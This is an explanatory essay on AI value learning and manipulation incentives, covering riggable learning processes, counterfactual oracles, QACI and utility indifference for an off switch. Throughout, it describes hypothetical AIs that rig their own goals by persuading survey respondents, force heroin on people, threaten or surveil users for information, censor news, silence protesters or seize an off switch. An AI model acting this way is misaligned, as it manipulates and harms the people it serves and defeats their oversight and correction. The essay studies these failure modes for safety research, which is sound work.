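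For the child who considers all four combinations equally likely, Armstrong and colleagues write out a matching process. It assigns a goal to each kind of family, where R_B is the reward function for banking and R_D the one for medicine:

- both parents would say "banker": 1.5 R_B − 0.5 R_D
- both would say "doctor": 1.5 R_D − 0.5 R_B
- they would disagree: 0.5 R_B + 0.5 R_D

A child whose mother says "banker" considers it equally likely that the father agrees or disagrees. The goals for these two possible families average to R_B, as in the original process. The goal now depends only on the family, but when both parents favour banking, it subtracts half the reward for medicine, something neither parent suggested.

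The theorem gives a worse result for the chess player. The matching process has to allow for environments in which flipping the switch changes how the coin lands, although nobody believes that it does. *Learning and manipulating learning* acknowledges that the larger set may need to include such "impossible" environments. Including them makes the process uninfluenceable, but the agent's best policy is still to flip the switch and lose on purpose. The theorem leaves optimal behaviour unchanged, so any manipulation that was optimal before remains optimal.

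Armstrong and colleagues make a riggable process unriggable by adding a correction to the goal after each action, so that the average goal stays where a default policy would have left it. In the version of the survey that sets the goal, if the default is no campaign, the average goal is 0.2 A + 0.8 B. The campaign would change this to 0.9 A + 0.1 B, so the correction subtracts 0.7 A and adds 0.7 B. After a campaign, the AI's goal is 0.3 A + 0.7 B if the reply is "A" and −0.7 A + 1.7 B if the reply is "B". Pursuing B is best in both cases, and the AI expects 3.8 from the campaign, the same as the AI with a settled target. The correction removes the incentive to persuade, even though the survey still doesn't report an existing fact.

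The protection also depends on what the goal rewards. A comment on *Learning and manipulating learning* describes a process that always selects the same reward function, which counts how often the human teacher smiles. No action can change this goal, so the process is uninfluenceable, but the agent has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with drugs that cause smiling. The commenter concludes that uninfluenceability, as defined mathematically, does not provide what its name suggests, and would add constraints that separate the teacher's mind from the rest of the environment. The AI from the earlier example that maximises satisfied wants has the same problem.

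An uninfluenceable process has a practical advantage over a merely unriggable one because it remains safe from rigging as the AI learns more. If the child who thinks all four combinations equally likely overhears that the mother favours banking and the father medicine, the child can now choose the career by choosing which parent to ask. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* compares this family with a "ghost" version in which the child would hear the same reply from either parent. The two versions give every history the same probability, but only the ghost version stays unriggable when the child gets extra information. Similarly, an AI that has no idea which of two survey wordings favours A cannot rig the result by choosing between them, but it can once a pilot study shows which wording does.

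### Learning the intended goal directly

Everitt and colleagues reach a similar design using causal diagrams. In their *direct learning*, the AI tries to maximise the intended reward function itself and uses data from people only to learn what that function is. No action can alter the intended function, and under three assumptions, the AI's only reason to alter the data is to make it more informative about that function.

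A real survey can easily violate these assumptions. One is that the data affect the world only through the AI's own actions. If a newspaper publishes the result and people change their plans in response, the AI may want a particular result because of its effect on those plans. Another is that the AI learns only about the intended function from the data. If the replies also reveal what respondents are about to do, the AI may redesign the survey to learn that instead. The third is that the rewards do not depend on the data themselves. This assumption fails if the value target includes how people feel about the answers they gave.

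In the grid of rocks and diamonds, a direct learner that trusts the user goes to the user as soon as possible, learns that diamonds are the goal, and gathers them. A direct learner would not update on information from a source it had reason to distrust.

Wanting better information can be harmful too. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates the user to learn more about their preferences. The AI in the survey example would accept a loss of up to 2 points for an accurate result, so it could pester, surveil or threaten people if that made their replies more revealing. Whether it does so depends on how much the candidate goals penalise such treatment, because direct learning itself doesn't rule it out.

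### When the AI misreads what people say

To learn from a reply, the AI has to know how probable that reply would be if the target were A and if it were B. Statisticians call this the likelihood. It is the weakest part of the approach because the AI never observes the target, so it cannot learn the likelihood by comparing replies with the truth. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the designers must specify the likelihood in advance.

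Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested modeling how people's answers depend on their values by assuming that people are approximately rational, so they choose better actions more often but sometimes make mistakes. Everitt and colleagues point out that this assumption does not describe data that the AI has tampered with. If a respondent's opinion comes from the AI's persuasion campaign, their answer is a result of that campaign, not an occasional mistake in pursuit of a settled goal.

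People's complaints may not correct the error. If someone tells the AI that it has misunderstood them, the AI treats the complaint as more data and interprets it with the same faulty likelihood. Everitt and colleagues note that a direct learner ignores updates that it judges to be uninformative. This is useful when the update is wrong, but it is a problem when the AI misjudges a correct update.

In *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, Armstrong calls the missing rules "bridging assumptions" because they connect facts about behaviour to conclusions about preferences. If someone keeps returning to a restaurant for the Sichuan hot pot and recommends it to friends, they probably like it. But if they owe money to the mobster who owns the restaurant, an observer can infer very little about their preferences from the same behaviour. People allow for such circumstances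 without thinking, but an AI needs a rule for doing so.

A rule that works at first can also fail when the AI gains new abilities. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that admits users to the secret part of a forum if they know the password, "Fidelio". While the bot can only check passwords or ask for them, a correct password is good evidence that the user has a right to enter. Once it can send any message, it can tell users the password and then receive credit for admitting them, so a correct password is no longer good evidence.

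### Can a consistent reasoner rig its own learning?

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher whose comments prompted Armstrong's post, argued that an assistance game rules out rigging. He traced the problem to designs that train one part of an AI to choose actions while a fixed rule interprets the results. The acting part can then learn and exploit facts that the rule ignores. In the survey, the acting part has learned that a campaign produces the reply "A", while the rule treats every "A" as honest, so the AI again expects 8.6 from persuasion. In an assistance game, the AI instead maximises its expected reward under its original beliefs about θ. A single consistent reasoner cannot expect to fool itself, so the best policy in the game cannot rig the learning process relative to those beliefs.

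Armstrong replied that a consistent reasoner with the wrong bridging assumptions can do the same thing. Suppose the AI learns that people normally refuse heroin when asked, but normally say yes if someone has already given it to them. Suppose it also assumes, as assistance games do, that people know their own reward function. One reward function that explains both facts is "this person wants heroin if they have been forced to take it, and otherwise does not". The AI's best policy may then be to force heroin on them, depending on which half of that function is easier to satisfy. This can happen without one part of the AI tricking another. Consistency makes the problem worse, because the AI can reach this conclusion just by knowing how people would react, even if no one has taken the drug.

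The same reasoning applies to the survey example, where the campaign changes the reply from "B" to "A" with probability 0.7. An AI that assumes people always report their true goal must conclude that a population whose reply would change has the fixed goal "A if there has been a campaign, and B if there has not". If the AI runs the campaign, it expects to satisfy A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, which gives 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 5 = 8.6. This matches the figure from the version in which the survey sets the goal, even though the AI treats the goal as settled throughout.

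Armstrong argues that designers can't simply exclude goals with conditions in them, because ordinary wants have conditions too. People want food when they are hungry but not when they are full, and a patient may want an operation only if they have agreed to it. An AI that serves the patient may reasonably try to obtain that agreement, which looks a lot like steering an answer. Armstrong also considers someone who dislikes strawberries but would come to love them after a few tries. Most people would let an AI argue for strawberries but not force heroin on anyone. To a sufficiently powerful AI, however, arguing and forcing may be almost the same thing, so the bridging assumptions have to distinguish them.

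Shah accepted most of this. He had claimed only that an optimal policy cannot rig learning relative to the game's own prior, and he agreed that a bad prior or update rule would cause trouble in other ways. He also agreed that assistance games don't come close to addressing the problem of changing preferences. The remaining disagreement was mainly about whether to call the result rigging. The respondents face a persuasion campaign whatever the result is called, so his argument protects them only if the AI's model of how people answer is right.

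### Ways to limit the damage

In an assistance game the person is also a player, and can deliberately tell the AI what they want. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, wrote that if he knew a second hit of heroin would really maximise utility, he would try to tell the AI so. Armstrong noted that the person can also warn the AI not to give them heroin, and thought this made assistance games slightly safer than learning from passive observation. But he expected this advantage to disappear with a superintelligent AI. Such an AI could predict when the person would give the warning, and would again depend entirely on its bridging assumptions to decide what the warning meant.

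Another safeguard is for the AI to notice when its model of people fails. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a robot that sees actions its model does not explain would typically lose "situational confidence" and choose not to act. This helps when none of the candidate goals fits what people do, but not when a strange goal fits perfectly, as "A if there has been a campaign" does. A short list of simple goals makes the AI more likely to see behavior it can't explain and stop, but also more likely to lack the right goal. With a list of 10^400 goals, the AI is less likely to stop when it should, because the list may contain a bad explanation for almost anything.

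A likelihood for surveys also has to allow for respondents who answer strategically. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that serves several people with different preferences. Results from voting theory suggest that these people may mislead the robot to get a better outcome for themselves. In one version, each person first shows their preferences by choosing among options that benefit them by different amounts, and the robot then maximises the total benefit to everyone. A person has to choose a worse option to mislead the robot, which reduces the incentive to do so. A survey lacks that protection because respondents give up nothing by ticking a misleading answer.

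Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, even to correct mistakes, it will almost certainly be riggable, because the AI can influence those people. To avoid rigging, designers have to settle a great deal rigorously in advance, including what words such as "asking" and "parent" refer to. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest looking for processes that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and change. In *Reward function learning the value function*, Armstrong considers accepting a little manipulation in exchange for a lot of useful learning. The survey example suggests a way to assess this compromise, since a campaign there benefits the AI only if it raises the probability of A by more than 0.25. A slightly riggable process can therefore be safe if exerting influence lowers the AI's score enough and the goals have similar scores.

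Everitt and colleagues propose keeping the direct learner but making it plan as if nobody will change its learning process. It then has no reason to resist or cause a change, so the user can replace the process if it starts to go wrong. This lets people correct the likelihood, but they have to notice the error themselves, because the AI would regard its own conclusions as well supported.

### Is there anything to find out?

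The approach also assumes that the fact exists. In the discussion below *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, one commenter imagines an optimist about value learning, such as Stuart Russell or Dylan Hadfield-Menell, responding to Armstrong's definitions. The optimist would say that of course the process should depend only on how things stood at the start. A pessimist would answer that people's ultimate values do not yet exist then.

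The commenter thinks many "narrow" values already exist, such as having a nice time or staying in control of one's AI systems. "Ambitious" values, about how the universe should go in the long run, would exist only after people had reflected for long enough to make them coherent, so they cannot have caused anything people did earlier. If that is right, the usual likelihood has the causal order wrong for ambitious values, because it treats behaviour as the result of values that did not exist when people acted.

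Another commenter objected that the values are already implicit in the algorithm a person's brain runs. Several interpretations may fit the same brain, but some are more natural than others, and a preference for simple explanations should identify the right ones. The commenter also asked why anyone would care now how a long reflection turned out if values appeared only at the end of it. The first commenter replied that caring about the reflection is itself one of the narrow values. The brain's algorithm produces a person's behaviour and, if they reflect for long enough, their ambitious values, but an AI that observes only the behaviour cannot assume those values caused it.

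Designers can avoid this dispute by choosing a target that plainly existed, such as the option most people would have named on the day before the AI started. The survey then measures something real, but the AI is tied to whatever people happened to think that day. What people would want after reflection is a better target, but designers who choose it have to explain how a reply given today is evidence about it.

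## Using the answers people would have given without the AI's influence

If designers take the value target from the day before the AI starts, they cannot use anything people decide later. They can avoid that limit by using counterfactual answers, which are the answers people would have given if the AI had followed a default policy such as staying switched off. The survey can then take place next year and reflect every change of mind people would have had anyway, while changes the AI causes do not affect the target.

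Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with three instructions about an envelope. If the AI is told to maximise the reward function that someone put in the envelope an hour ago, it can only find out what was written. If it is told to maximise whatever reward function the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write one itself. In the counterfactual version, it is told to maximise the reward function the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had turned the AI on. The AI could still put its own message in the envelope, but it would gain nothing by doing so, because that message is no evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

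### Turning any learning process into a counterfactual one

The same change works on any learning process. The designers start with their original process, P(R | h), and choose a default policy, π. For each possible environment, μ, they work out how likely the default policy is to produce each history, look up what the original process would conclude from it, and average the conclusions:

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) × P(R | h).

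The resulting rule, η_π, assigns probabilities to reward functions based only on the environment. It does not depend on the AI's real actions, so the new process is uninfluenceable. The AI's observations still matter, but only as evidence about which environment it is in.

If the default in the survey example is to send the questionnaire and otherwise leave people alone, the AI has no more to gain from the persuasion campaign than an AI with a settled target does. This holds even if people have not made up their minds when the AI starts.

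If the environment contains real chance, the formula can make the AI ignore the answer people actually give. Suppose the AI knows everything about the population, but the answer is still random and A wins only 20 per cent of the time. The average is then 0.2 A + 0.8 B, and no observation can change it. If the AI sent the questionnaire without influencing anyone and received the reply "A", it would still pursue B. Designers can prevent this by treating chance as uncertainty about which of many deterministic environments the AI is in. Each of those environments has a single answer, so the reply is evidence about which one the AI is in.

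### The gridworld experiment

Armstrong and colleagues tested the construction on the example of the child who asks a parent which career to value. The world is a 4-by-3 grid. The agent starts with money one square to its north, a stethoscope one square to its south, the father one square to its west and the mother two squares to its east. The banker's reward function gives 10 for the money, the doctor's gives 1 for the stethoscope, and both subtract 0.1 every turn. The first parent the agent visits determines its goal. If it visits neither, its goal stays an even mixture of the two reward functions.

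The experiment compares an ordinary agent, which follows that rule, with a counterfactual agent. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk straight east to the mother, so its goal is whatever the mother would say. Both agents learned by Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method for estimating how much reward each action leads to. The researchers ran each set-up 1,000 times. The scores below use the mother's standard.

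| What the agent believes about the parents | Ordinary agent | Counterfactual agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | Takes the money at once: 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking: −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope: 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him: 2.45 | Asks the mother and obeys her: 5.0 |
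| They agree, and either career is equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him: 5.2 | Asks the father and obeys him: 5.2 |

When the mother is going to say "banker", the ordinary agent already knows it, but its goal becomes banking only once it has heard her, so it spends four extra turns asking. When both parents favour medicine, it avoids them and collects the money, which its mixed goal values at half of 10. It therefore earns 4.9 by its own goal but nothing by the goal either parent would have given it. When it cannot predict the answers, it asks the father because he is nearer. The parents disagree half the time, and then it collects the wrong object and scores −0.3, which lowers its average from 5.2 to 2.45.

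The researchers stipulated that the default policy's answer was the correct one. The gap between 5.0 and 2.45 depends entirely on that choice, since if the default had been to walk west to the father, both agents would have asked him and scored 5.2. The other two gaps depend less on it, because the detour to the mother wastes reward by either career's standard, and when both parents say "doctor", it doesn't matter whose answer is treated as correct. So the experiment is good evidence that the construction prevents pointless questions and deliberate ignorance, at least for an agent that knows its small world this well, but it doesn't help designers decide which parent to trust.

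### A real world paired with an imagined one

Everitt and colleagues describe a similar design, the counterfactual reward function, with a causal diagram that contains most variables twice. One copy represents what actually happens after the AI's actions, and the other, counterfactual copy represents what would have happened if a fixed safe policy had chosen the actions. The reward at each step comes from applying the counterfactual reward function to the actual state of the world. The AI is therefore rewarded for what it actually brings about, by the standard people would have set if it had behaved safely. In the diagram, no arrow leads from the AI's actions to the counterfactual reward function. Under assumptions like those for direct learning, the AI's only reason to interfere with the actual reward function is to learn more about the counterfactual one.

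On their grid of rocks and diamonds, an agent following the safe policy goes to the user and stays there. An agent that has learned from experience how the user makes corrections can predict that the user would have told it to value diamonds, so it gathers diamonds whether or not anyone has corrected it.

One advantage of the design over treating answers as evidence about hidden values is that it needs no likelihood, because the AI only has to predict what people would say or do, and it observes that kind of behavior. However, Everitt and colleagues add the condition that whatever produces people's corrections must be learnable and must work the same way in the real world and the imagined one.

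### Oracles that earn reward only when nobody reads them

Instead of only imagining the counterfactual, designers can make it happen now and then. An oracle is an AI that does nothing except answer questions. If its reward depends on the accuracy of its predictions, it may choose a prediction that brings about its own truth, or an answer that persuades its readers to give it more control. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose an oracle that earns nothing from answers that people read. Their design has two branches:

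- With some small probability, an "erasure event" hides the answer from everyone. An automated system waits, records what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
- Otherwise, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read its answer.

The oracle's reward is I × S(F, o), where *I* is 1 if its answer is erased before anyone reads it and 0 otherwise, *F* is the quantity in question, *o* is the prediction, and *S* is a proper scoring rule, such as −(F − o)². Under a proper scoring rule, reporting the true expected value earns the best expected score, so the oracle reports the value it expects *F* to have when nobody reads its answer.

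The researchers trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, a company earned a fixed profit. If people saw it, the company earned 70 per cent of that profit plus 60 per cent of the predicted profit. Suppose the fixed profit is 6. Publishing a prediction of 6 raises the real profit to 7.8, which makes the prediction wrong. A published prediction of 10.5 would come true, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, so an oracle rewarded for accuracy on published answers would have an incentive to give it. The network, a counterfactual oracle, learned to predict 6. Its error fell to zero on the hidden predictions but not on the published ones. That might be a drawback for an investor, but designers who want a survey to set a goal need the unpublished figure.

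An earlier post, *Un-manipulable counterfactuals* (Armstrong, 2015), gave the general method. The designers pick a random event that the AI cannot affect, such as a chaotic process or the sealed record of a past one, and make the thing they care about depend on it. The counterfactual is then the other outcome of that event.

Randomness matters because "what people say when there is no campaign" is ambiguous. Suppose an early poll tells the AI for certain how people will answer, and the AI campaigns only when they are going to choose B. People then choose A in every case without a campaign. If the specification sets the target by looking at those cases, A is certain to be the target, and the AI expects 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 9 = 9.2. This is an evidential counterfactual, which is based on what usually accompanies an event. A causal counterfactual holds the people fixed and removes the campaign,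 so A keeps its probability of 0.2. In the discussion of *the best value indifference method so far*, the post's author accepted a correction on this point and agreed that the AI can influence the evidential version but not the causal one. If a lottery decides whether the AI may campaign, the two versions give the same result, because the lottery's outcome is independent of what people think.

In a comment on Armstrong's 2015 post, Christiano objected that the recipe works badly if the chosen event is extremely rare. An AI reasoning about a one-in-a-million case may reach strange conclusions about what kind of world would contain it, and people may behave strangely in that case too. Armstrong had imagined a button that almost always sets off explosives, and an AI that plans as though the explosives will never go off. Christiano pointed out that when such a button fails, the people who pressed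 it will probably panic and turn the machine off anyway. Similarly, if a lottery keeps a long-awaited AI switched off one time in a million, a survey held that week may mostly measure alarm about a broken machine. He thought reasonably likely events were a natural choice, but a lottery that keeps the AI off one time in ten loses a tenth of the AI's work.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an oracle whose erasure events happen only in the imagined world it uses for planning. Its users never lose a real answer, but they also have no real erased cases to check the imagined ones against.

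Some readers doubt that the device is useful beyond oracles. A commenter on *problems with counterfactual oracles* thought it unclear that adding it to another design, such as an assistance game, would reduce the incentive to manipulate. An oracle can shut down before anyone reads its answer, but an AI that acts in the world for years keeps interacting with the people whose answers are supposed to be free of its influence.

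### The question-answer counterfactual interval

Tamsin Leake, of the research organisation Orthogonal, proposed avoiding this difficulty by having people finish answering before the AI does anything. In this proposal, called the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), the counterfactual changes the question and keeps the AI's behaviour fixed. The AI's goal depends on what a particular person would have answered on a particular day if they had found a different file on their computer.

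The interval is an ordinary event in which a program generates a very large random file and puts it on the person's computer. The person looks at it, spends perhaps a day on it, and sends a file back. The AI does nothing until then. The random file is meaningless and marks a place in the world where a question could have been.

The hard part is specifying that place in pure mathematics. Leake and Persson wrote out a definition that works roughly as follows.

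1. **List the possible universes.** The definition ranges over every universe that a computer program could generate, and gives each one a weight. One of them, presumably, is ours.
2. **Find the right time.** It looks for two large records of observations that the designers made, one from before the random file existed and one from between that moment and the AI's launch. These narrow down where and when to look.
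3. **Find the file.** It considers pairs of programs. One program takes the complete state of a universe and splits it into the file and everything else. The other takes any file of the same length, together with everything else, and rebuilds a complete state. The definition favours pairs that are short and fast, and whose rebuilt worlds share as much of their past as possible with the original.
4. **Replace the file.** The second program puts a readable question where the random file was, for example a request for a good way of scoring actions.
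5. **Run the altered world forward.** The definition looks for the person's answer in the future of that altered world. A signature, computed from the question and the answer together, distinguishes the answer from any other data.
6. **Use the answer.** It reads the answer as a piece of formal mathematics that gives every available action a score between 0 and 1, and it combines the scores from all the candidate universes. The AI tries to find an action with a high combined score.

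The third step requires the file to be large and random. A program that contained the file would be at least as long as the file, while one that reads it from a certain computer's memory can be much shorter, so the preference for short programs favours those that read the file from the world. Several gigabytes of random data are unlikely to occur twice by accident, so a program that finds them has probably found the right computer. Leake and Persson also choose the matching state that is closest in time, so that nobody can pass off a later copy of the file as the original.

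One day is too short to work out what an AI should value, so the person can answer by asking for another interval. They write down their progress, and the definition gives those notes, as a new question, to the same person on the same day. This repeats until the person marks an answer as final. The process resembles Christiano's 2012 definition, in which an emulated person deliberates for a long time, but it doesn't need a brain emulation because the description of the person comes from the world that contains them.

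A person who finds a readable file also knows that they are in a hypothetical run, since the real file was random. They can prepare for that beforehand, unlike people in a surprise counterfactual.

Leake considered the objection that the AI would ask whatever question manipulates the person into giving an answer that makes its job easy. She replied that the AI doesn't write the questions. The designers fix the first one, and the person writes the rest. The AI also can't physically affect the interval, because the interval ends before the AI launches.

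The weak point is the search for the right place. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, which sets out an earlier version, warns that programs that work on the real world may return garbage on altered worlds, and that this garbage could drown out the real answers. It also warns that the search may find some other answerer. If the search can look anywhere in time, intelligent agents in the future could set themselves up as easy-to-find "users" and take over the AI's goal. The sketch suggests favouring answerers whose answers helped to cause the AI, and the later requirement about the order of the two records serves the same purpose. The person may also not know how to turn an opinion about an action into a number, so the sketch suggests asking them to compare two actions, then asking again with the order reversed and counting the preference only if the replies agree.

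Combining the scores also has a drawback, because bad answerers with 5 per cent of the total weight would have some effect on every score, and an action they rate very highly could win. Drawing a single universe at random would avoid this 95 per cent of the time and fail completely the other 5 per cent. Leake and Persson mention replacing simple averaging with a bargaining method, to make it harder for one scoring function to threaten the others.

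### Which default?

All of these designs remove the AI's incentive to change the answer by referring to a hypothetical case in which the AI acted differently. Someone has to specify what the AI does in that case, and that choice can determine the target.

If the default is that nobody ever switched the AI on, which is the obvious choice, people's survey answers may reflect their reaction to finding it off. People who build an AI and then find it switched off don't carry on as if they had never built it. They look for the fault, start another system or lose their funding. If the AI is on but does nothing, people may spend their time wondering why. A default in which the AI only learns as much as it can would produce better-informed answers. Actually running such an AI would be dangerous, since an AI that cares only about learning may treat people badly to get information. Using this policy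 as a default is much safer because the AI never carries it out, but a prediction of what people would say under interrogation is still a poor guide to what they want.

Everitt and colleagues recommend a policy designed to influence the reward function as little as possible, and suggest that the result may be a good indication of what a user wants when nobody has manipulated them. But the construction removes only the AI's influence, so if an advertiser would have talked people into B, the counterfactual answer is B. It also removes the AI's honest help along with its manipulation. If people would have chosen B only because they lacked a fact the AI could have told them, the target is still B.

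A survey's wording and date can affect the answer, so there may be no neutral default. Designers could work out the answer under several reasonable defaults and have the AI hold back where the answers differ. If they differ often, the AI will not do much. Still, the designers can settle the choice of default before launch, and the AI cannot change it afterwards or gain anything by trying.

### When the survey exists only because the AI asked for it

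If the default is inaction and the AI sends the questionnaires, no survey takes place in the imagined world, so the design meant to prevent deliberate ignorance makes that ignorance permanent. In the gridworld, an agent whose default is to stand still asks neither parent in the imagined world, so its counterfactual goal is the even mixture, whatever the parents think. It goes straight for the money, even if both parents would have said "doctor".

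The standard reply is to include the asking in the default. The gridworld agent walks to the mother by default, the safe policy on the grid of rocks and diamonds goes to the user, and QACI delivers a file before the AI starts. Armstrong and O'Rourke attach a similar condition to their oracle. Asking it whether a medical treatment will work produces useful information only if people actually test the treatment after the oracle's answer is erased. Similarly, somebody has to be ready to run a survey if the AI stays silent.

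That works for questions people could have answered anyway, like the choice between A and B, but less well for questions that the AI's own activity raises. If the AI invents a way to edit memories, the people in the imagined world have never heard of it, so they can't say whether they approve. Someone could describe the invention to them, but if the AI chooses the description, it gains a new way to influence their answer. QACI partly addresses this by allowing the person's final answer to be a mathematical rule that takes the candidate universe as an input. The verdict can then depend on facts that the person never saw and the AI never described, but the person still has to write a rule that handles inventions they have not imagined.

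Other AI systems make it harder to imagine a world free of AI influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that after an erasure, people must not put the same question to a second oracle. If the first oracle expects them to, it will predict a world shaped by the second oracle's answer, and the safeguard fails. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) raises the more general doubt that anyone could keep an oracle singular and isolated, since building one is presumably evidence that others could exist. An oracle that imagines its own absence might predict that people would build another oracle to ask, which would make the same prediction about a third, and so on. It could instead assume that nobody can read any oracle's predictions, which stops the regress but makes the imagined world less like the real one. If several companies each run a counterfactual oracle, they would also have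 to coordinate their erasures. Otherwise each oracle learns from cases in which people were reading the others.

### Predicting a world that drifts away

On the first day, the real world is nearly the same as the world without the AI, so people's real answers are good evidence of what they would have said without its influence. After twenty years of the AI's work, the two worlds may have little in common. Different people will have been born, and people who were already alive will have had different jobs and read different books. If the target is what people would have said in the twentieth year without the AI, those people do not exist, so the AI cannot ask them and nobody can catch its mistakes by comparing its estimates with their answers.

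Everitt and colleagues' condition also becomes harder to meet over time. The AI may know exactly how today's users correct a machine, but it has less reason to think that the same mechanisms would operate in a society that had gone without the AI for two decades.

An AI in this position might also do harm to get better evidence. Its one remaining reason to affect people's answers is to make them more informative about what people would have said without its influence. Answers from a town that has never heard of the AI would be very informative, so the AI could keep a town unaware of it by controlling what news gets in.

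Regular random erasures are one remedy, because they keep producing real cases in which nobody acted on the AI's output. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* explains the method in familiar machine-learning terms, as a system that keeps learning from randomly chosen cases while people use it. Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes the problem this addresses, which is that engineers normally collect data, train a system and then deploy it, so the data become less relevant as the world changes. For the survey, designers could keep the AI out of a few randomly chosen towns and use their replies to estimate what the other towns would have said without it. The control towns would still trade with the rest and read about the AI in the news, so their replies would show how people answer when the AI is temporarily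 kept away from them, but reveal little about how they would answer in a world that never had it.

Old data alone cannot determine which kind of prediction a system has learned to make. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* considers oracles trained on historical records and points out that many policies fit such records equally well, including some that predict the real world and some that predict a counterfactual one. If nobody read the oracle's output while the records were accumulating, the two kinds of prediction agree on every example and differ only after deployment.

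QACI avoids most of the drift because its interval lasts about a day and ends before launch. But the only real run used a random file, so the AI has no example of this person answering a sensible question in this setting, and it may have to predict a long chain of such answers, each depending on the last. Leake accepts that nobody could compute the definition exactly and relies on the AI to make reasonable guesses, with help from living people if needed. The sketch adds that even an ordinary human mind can make some helpful guesses about which actions the process would favour. That seems right for easy questions, such as whether the person would want everyone dead, but it is less reassuring for the close questions that such a long deliberation is supposed to settle.

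### Later changes of mind

An AI with a counterfactual goal has no reason to change people's minds in order to change its target, and for the same reason it need not follow them when they change their minds on their own. Everitt and colleagues note that such an agent may ignore a real correction if people would not have made it under the safe policy. Suppose people would have chosen B without the AI. After living with the AI's version of B for five years, they find that it makes them miserable, and all ask for A. Nobody in the imagined world has had that experience, so the target is still B. If people's protests get in the way, the AI has a reason to deceive or silence them.

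Designers could have the target track what people would have wanted at each date in the imagined world without the AI. (Natural-shifts objectives for recommender systems use a similar comparison.) This preserves the changes that would have happened anyway, but it depends on predictions that get less accurate every year, and it still excludes everything people learn from living with the AI.

Leake presents QACI as a dialogue. One character objects that people want an AI to satisfy their values as those values evolve, not lock them in. Another replies that everyone would want to lock in some values, such as never becoming a person who wants everybody to suffer. A reasonable person inside the interval would also ask for a world in which people can keep reflecting and choose their own values, rather than for today's tastes to last forever.

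The reply is good as far as the goal's wording goes, but an AI that gives people whatever they come to choose has a reason to influence their choices, just as the AI that maximises satisfied wants does. The person in the interval, like Christiano's deliberators, would have to rule out interference in advance and anticipate the methods of an AI far more capable than they are.

Everitt and colleagues also give this design the more modest protection they give the direct learner, which is to plan as if nobody will change the learning process. The miserable users could then replace the counterfactual rule with one that follows their current instructions. The AI would respond to their corrections again, but its goal would also depend again on what they can be persuaded to say.

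## Removing the AI's reason to affect the answers

Designers can let the AI's goal depend on people's real answers, so that the goal takes account of what people learn from living with the AI. They then have to change the AI's incentives so that it gains nothing by getting one answer rather than another.

### Compensating for the less convenient answer

Armstrong first devised indifference for an off switch. An AI that expects someone to press the switch has a reason to seize it first. To remove that reason, Armstrong changes the AI's values so that it rates shutting down as highly as continuing to run. He does this rather than make the AI believe that nobody will ever press the switch, because a false belief in a very capable system could have unpredictable effects.

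The same correction works for a survey. Let U(w) be the score of a complete course of events, *w*, by the standard of whichever option wins. The AI maximises a corrected score, U′:

- if the reply is "B", U′(w) = U(w)
- if the reply is "A", U′(w) = U(w) − E(U | A) + E(U | B)

E(U | A) and E(U | B) are the scores the AI expects after each reply. In the survey example these are 10 and 6, so the correction subtracts 4 whenever A wins, and both replies are then worth 6. If the AI runs the persuasion campaign, it expects 0.9 × (9 − 4) + 0.1 × 5 = 5, which is less than 6, so it leaves the respondents alone. The correction lowers the score of every outcome in which A wins by the same amount, so an AI that receives the reply "A" still pursues A as well as it can.

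The correction has to be accurate. Suppose the designers think A is worth 9 and subtract only 3. A is then worth 7 and B is worth 6, so the AI expects 6.2 if it does nothing and 5.9 if it campaigns. It still does nothing, but only because campaigning takes so many resources. Adding a leading phrase to the questionnaire takes almost none, so any remaining gap between A and B gives the AI a reason to do it.

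The AI could also create a gap itself. With a fixed correction of 4, it could buy equipment that raises its score under A from 10 to 12. A would then be worth 8, which would give the AI a reason to persuade people to choose A. Armstrong's general formula prevents this. It groups the possible courses of events so that the AI cannot change the probabilities within a group before the reply, and it calculates a separate correction for each group. Once the AI has the equipment, the correction is 6, so A is worth 6 again.

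With the recalculated correction, the AI values everything it does before the survey only by how it affects the score under B. Suppose it can sell the machinery it would need for A. The sale lowers its score under A from 10 to 2 and raises its score under B from 6 to 6.1. The correction then makes both replies worth 6.1, up from 6, so the AI sells even if A is almost certain to win. Armstrong accepts that an indifferent agent will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now. He says indifference requires this behavior, though it may be undesirable.

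His second formula covers an AI that is already pursuing one goal, *u*, and switches to another, *v*, when it receives a signal. After the switch, it maximises

U = v − E(v | u → v) + E(u | u → u) + C.

Here *u* → *v* means that the signal gets through, *u* → *u* means that something blocks it and the goal stays the same, and *C* is a constant left over from earlier switches. The formula subtracts the score the AI expects under its new goal and adds the score it would have expected under the old one. To define "the goal stays the same", Armstrong sends the signal through a random process with a tiny chance of blocking it permanently. He proves that the AI maximises *u* until the switch and *v* afterwards, and gains nothing by causing or preventing the switch, as long as its possible scores are bounded.

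### Judging plans by the current goal

Schmidhuber's proposed remedy for tampering is an AI that judges its plans by its current reward function. Such an AI needs no correction. Everitt and colleagues express the difference between this AI and an ordinary agent as a change in the sum being maximised. At step *k*, an ordinary agent maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t) over future steps *t*, where S_t is the state of the world and Θ_t is the setting of the reward function at step *t*. An agent that uses its current reward function maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k), with the setting fixed at its present value.

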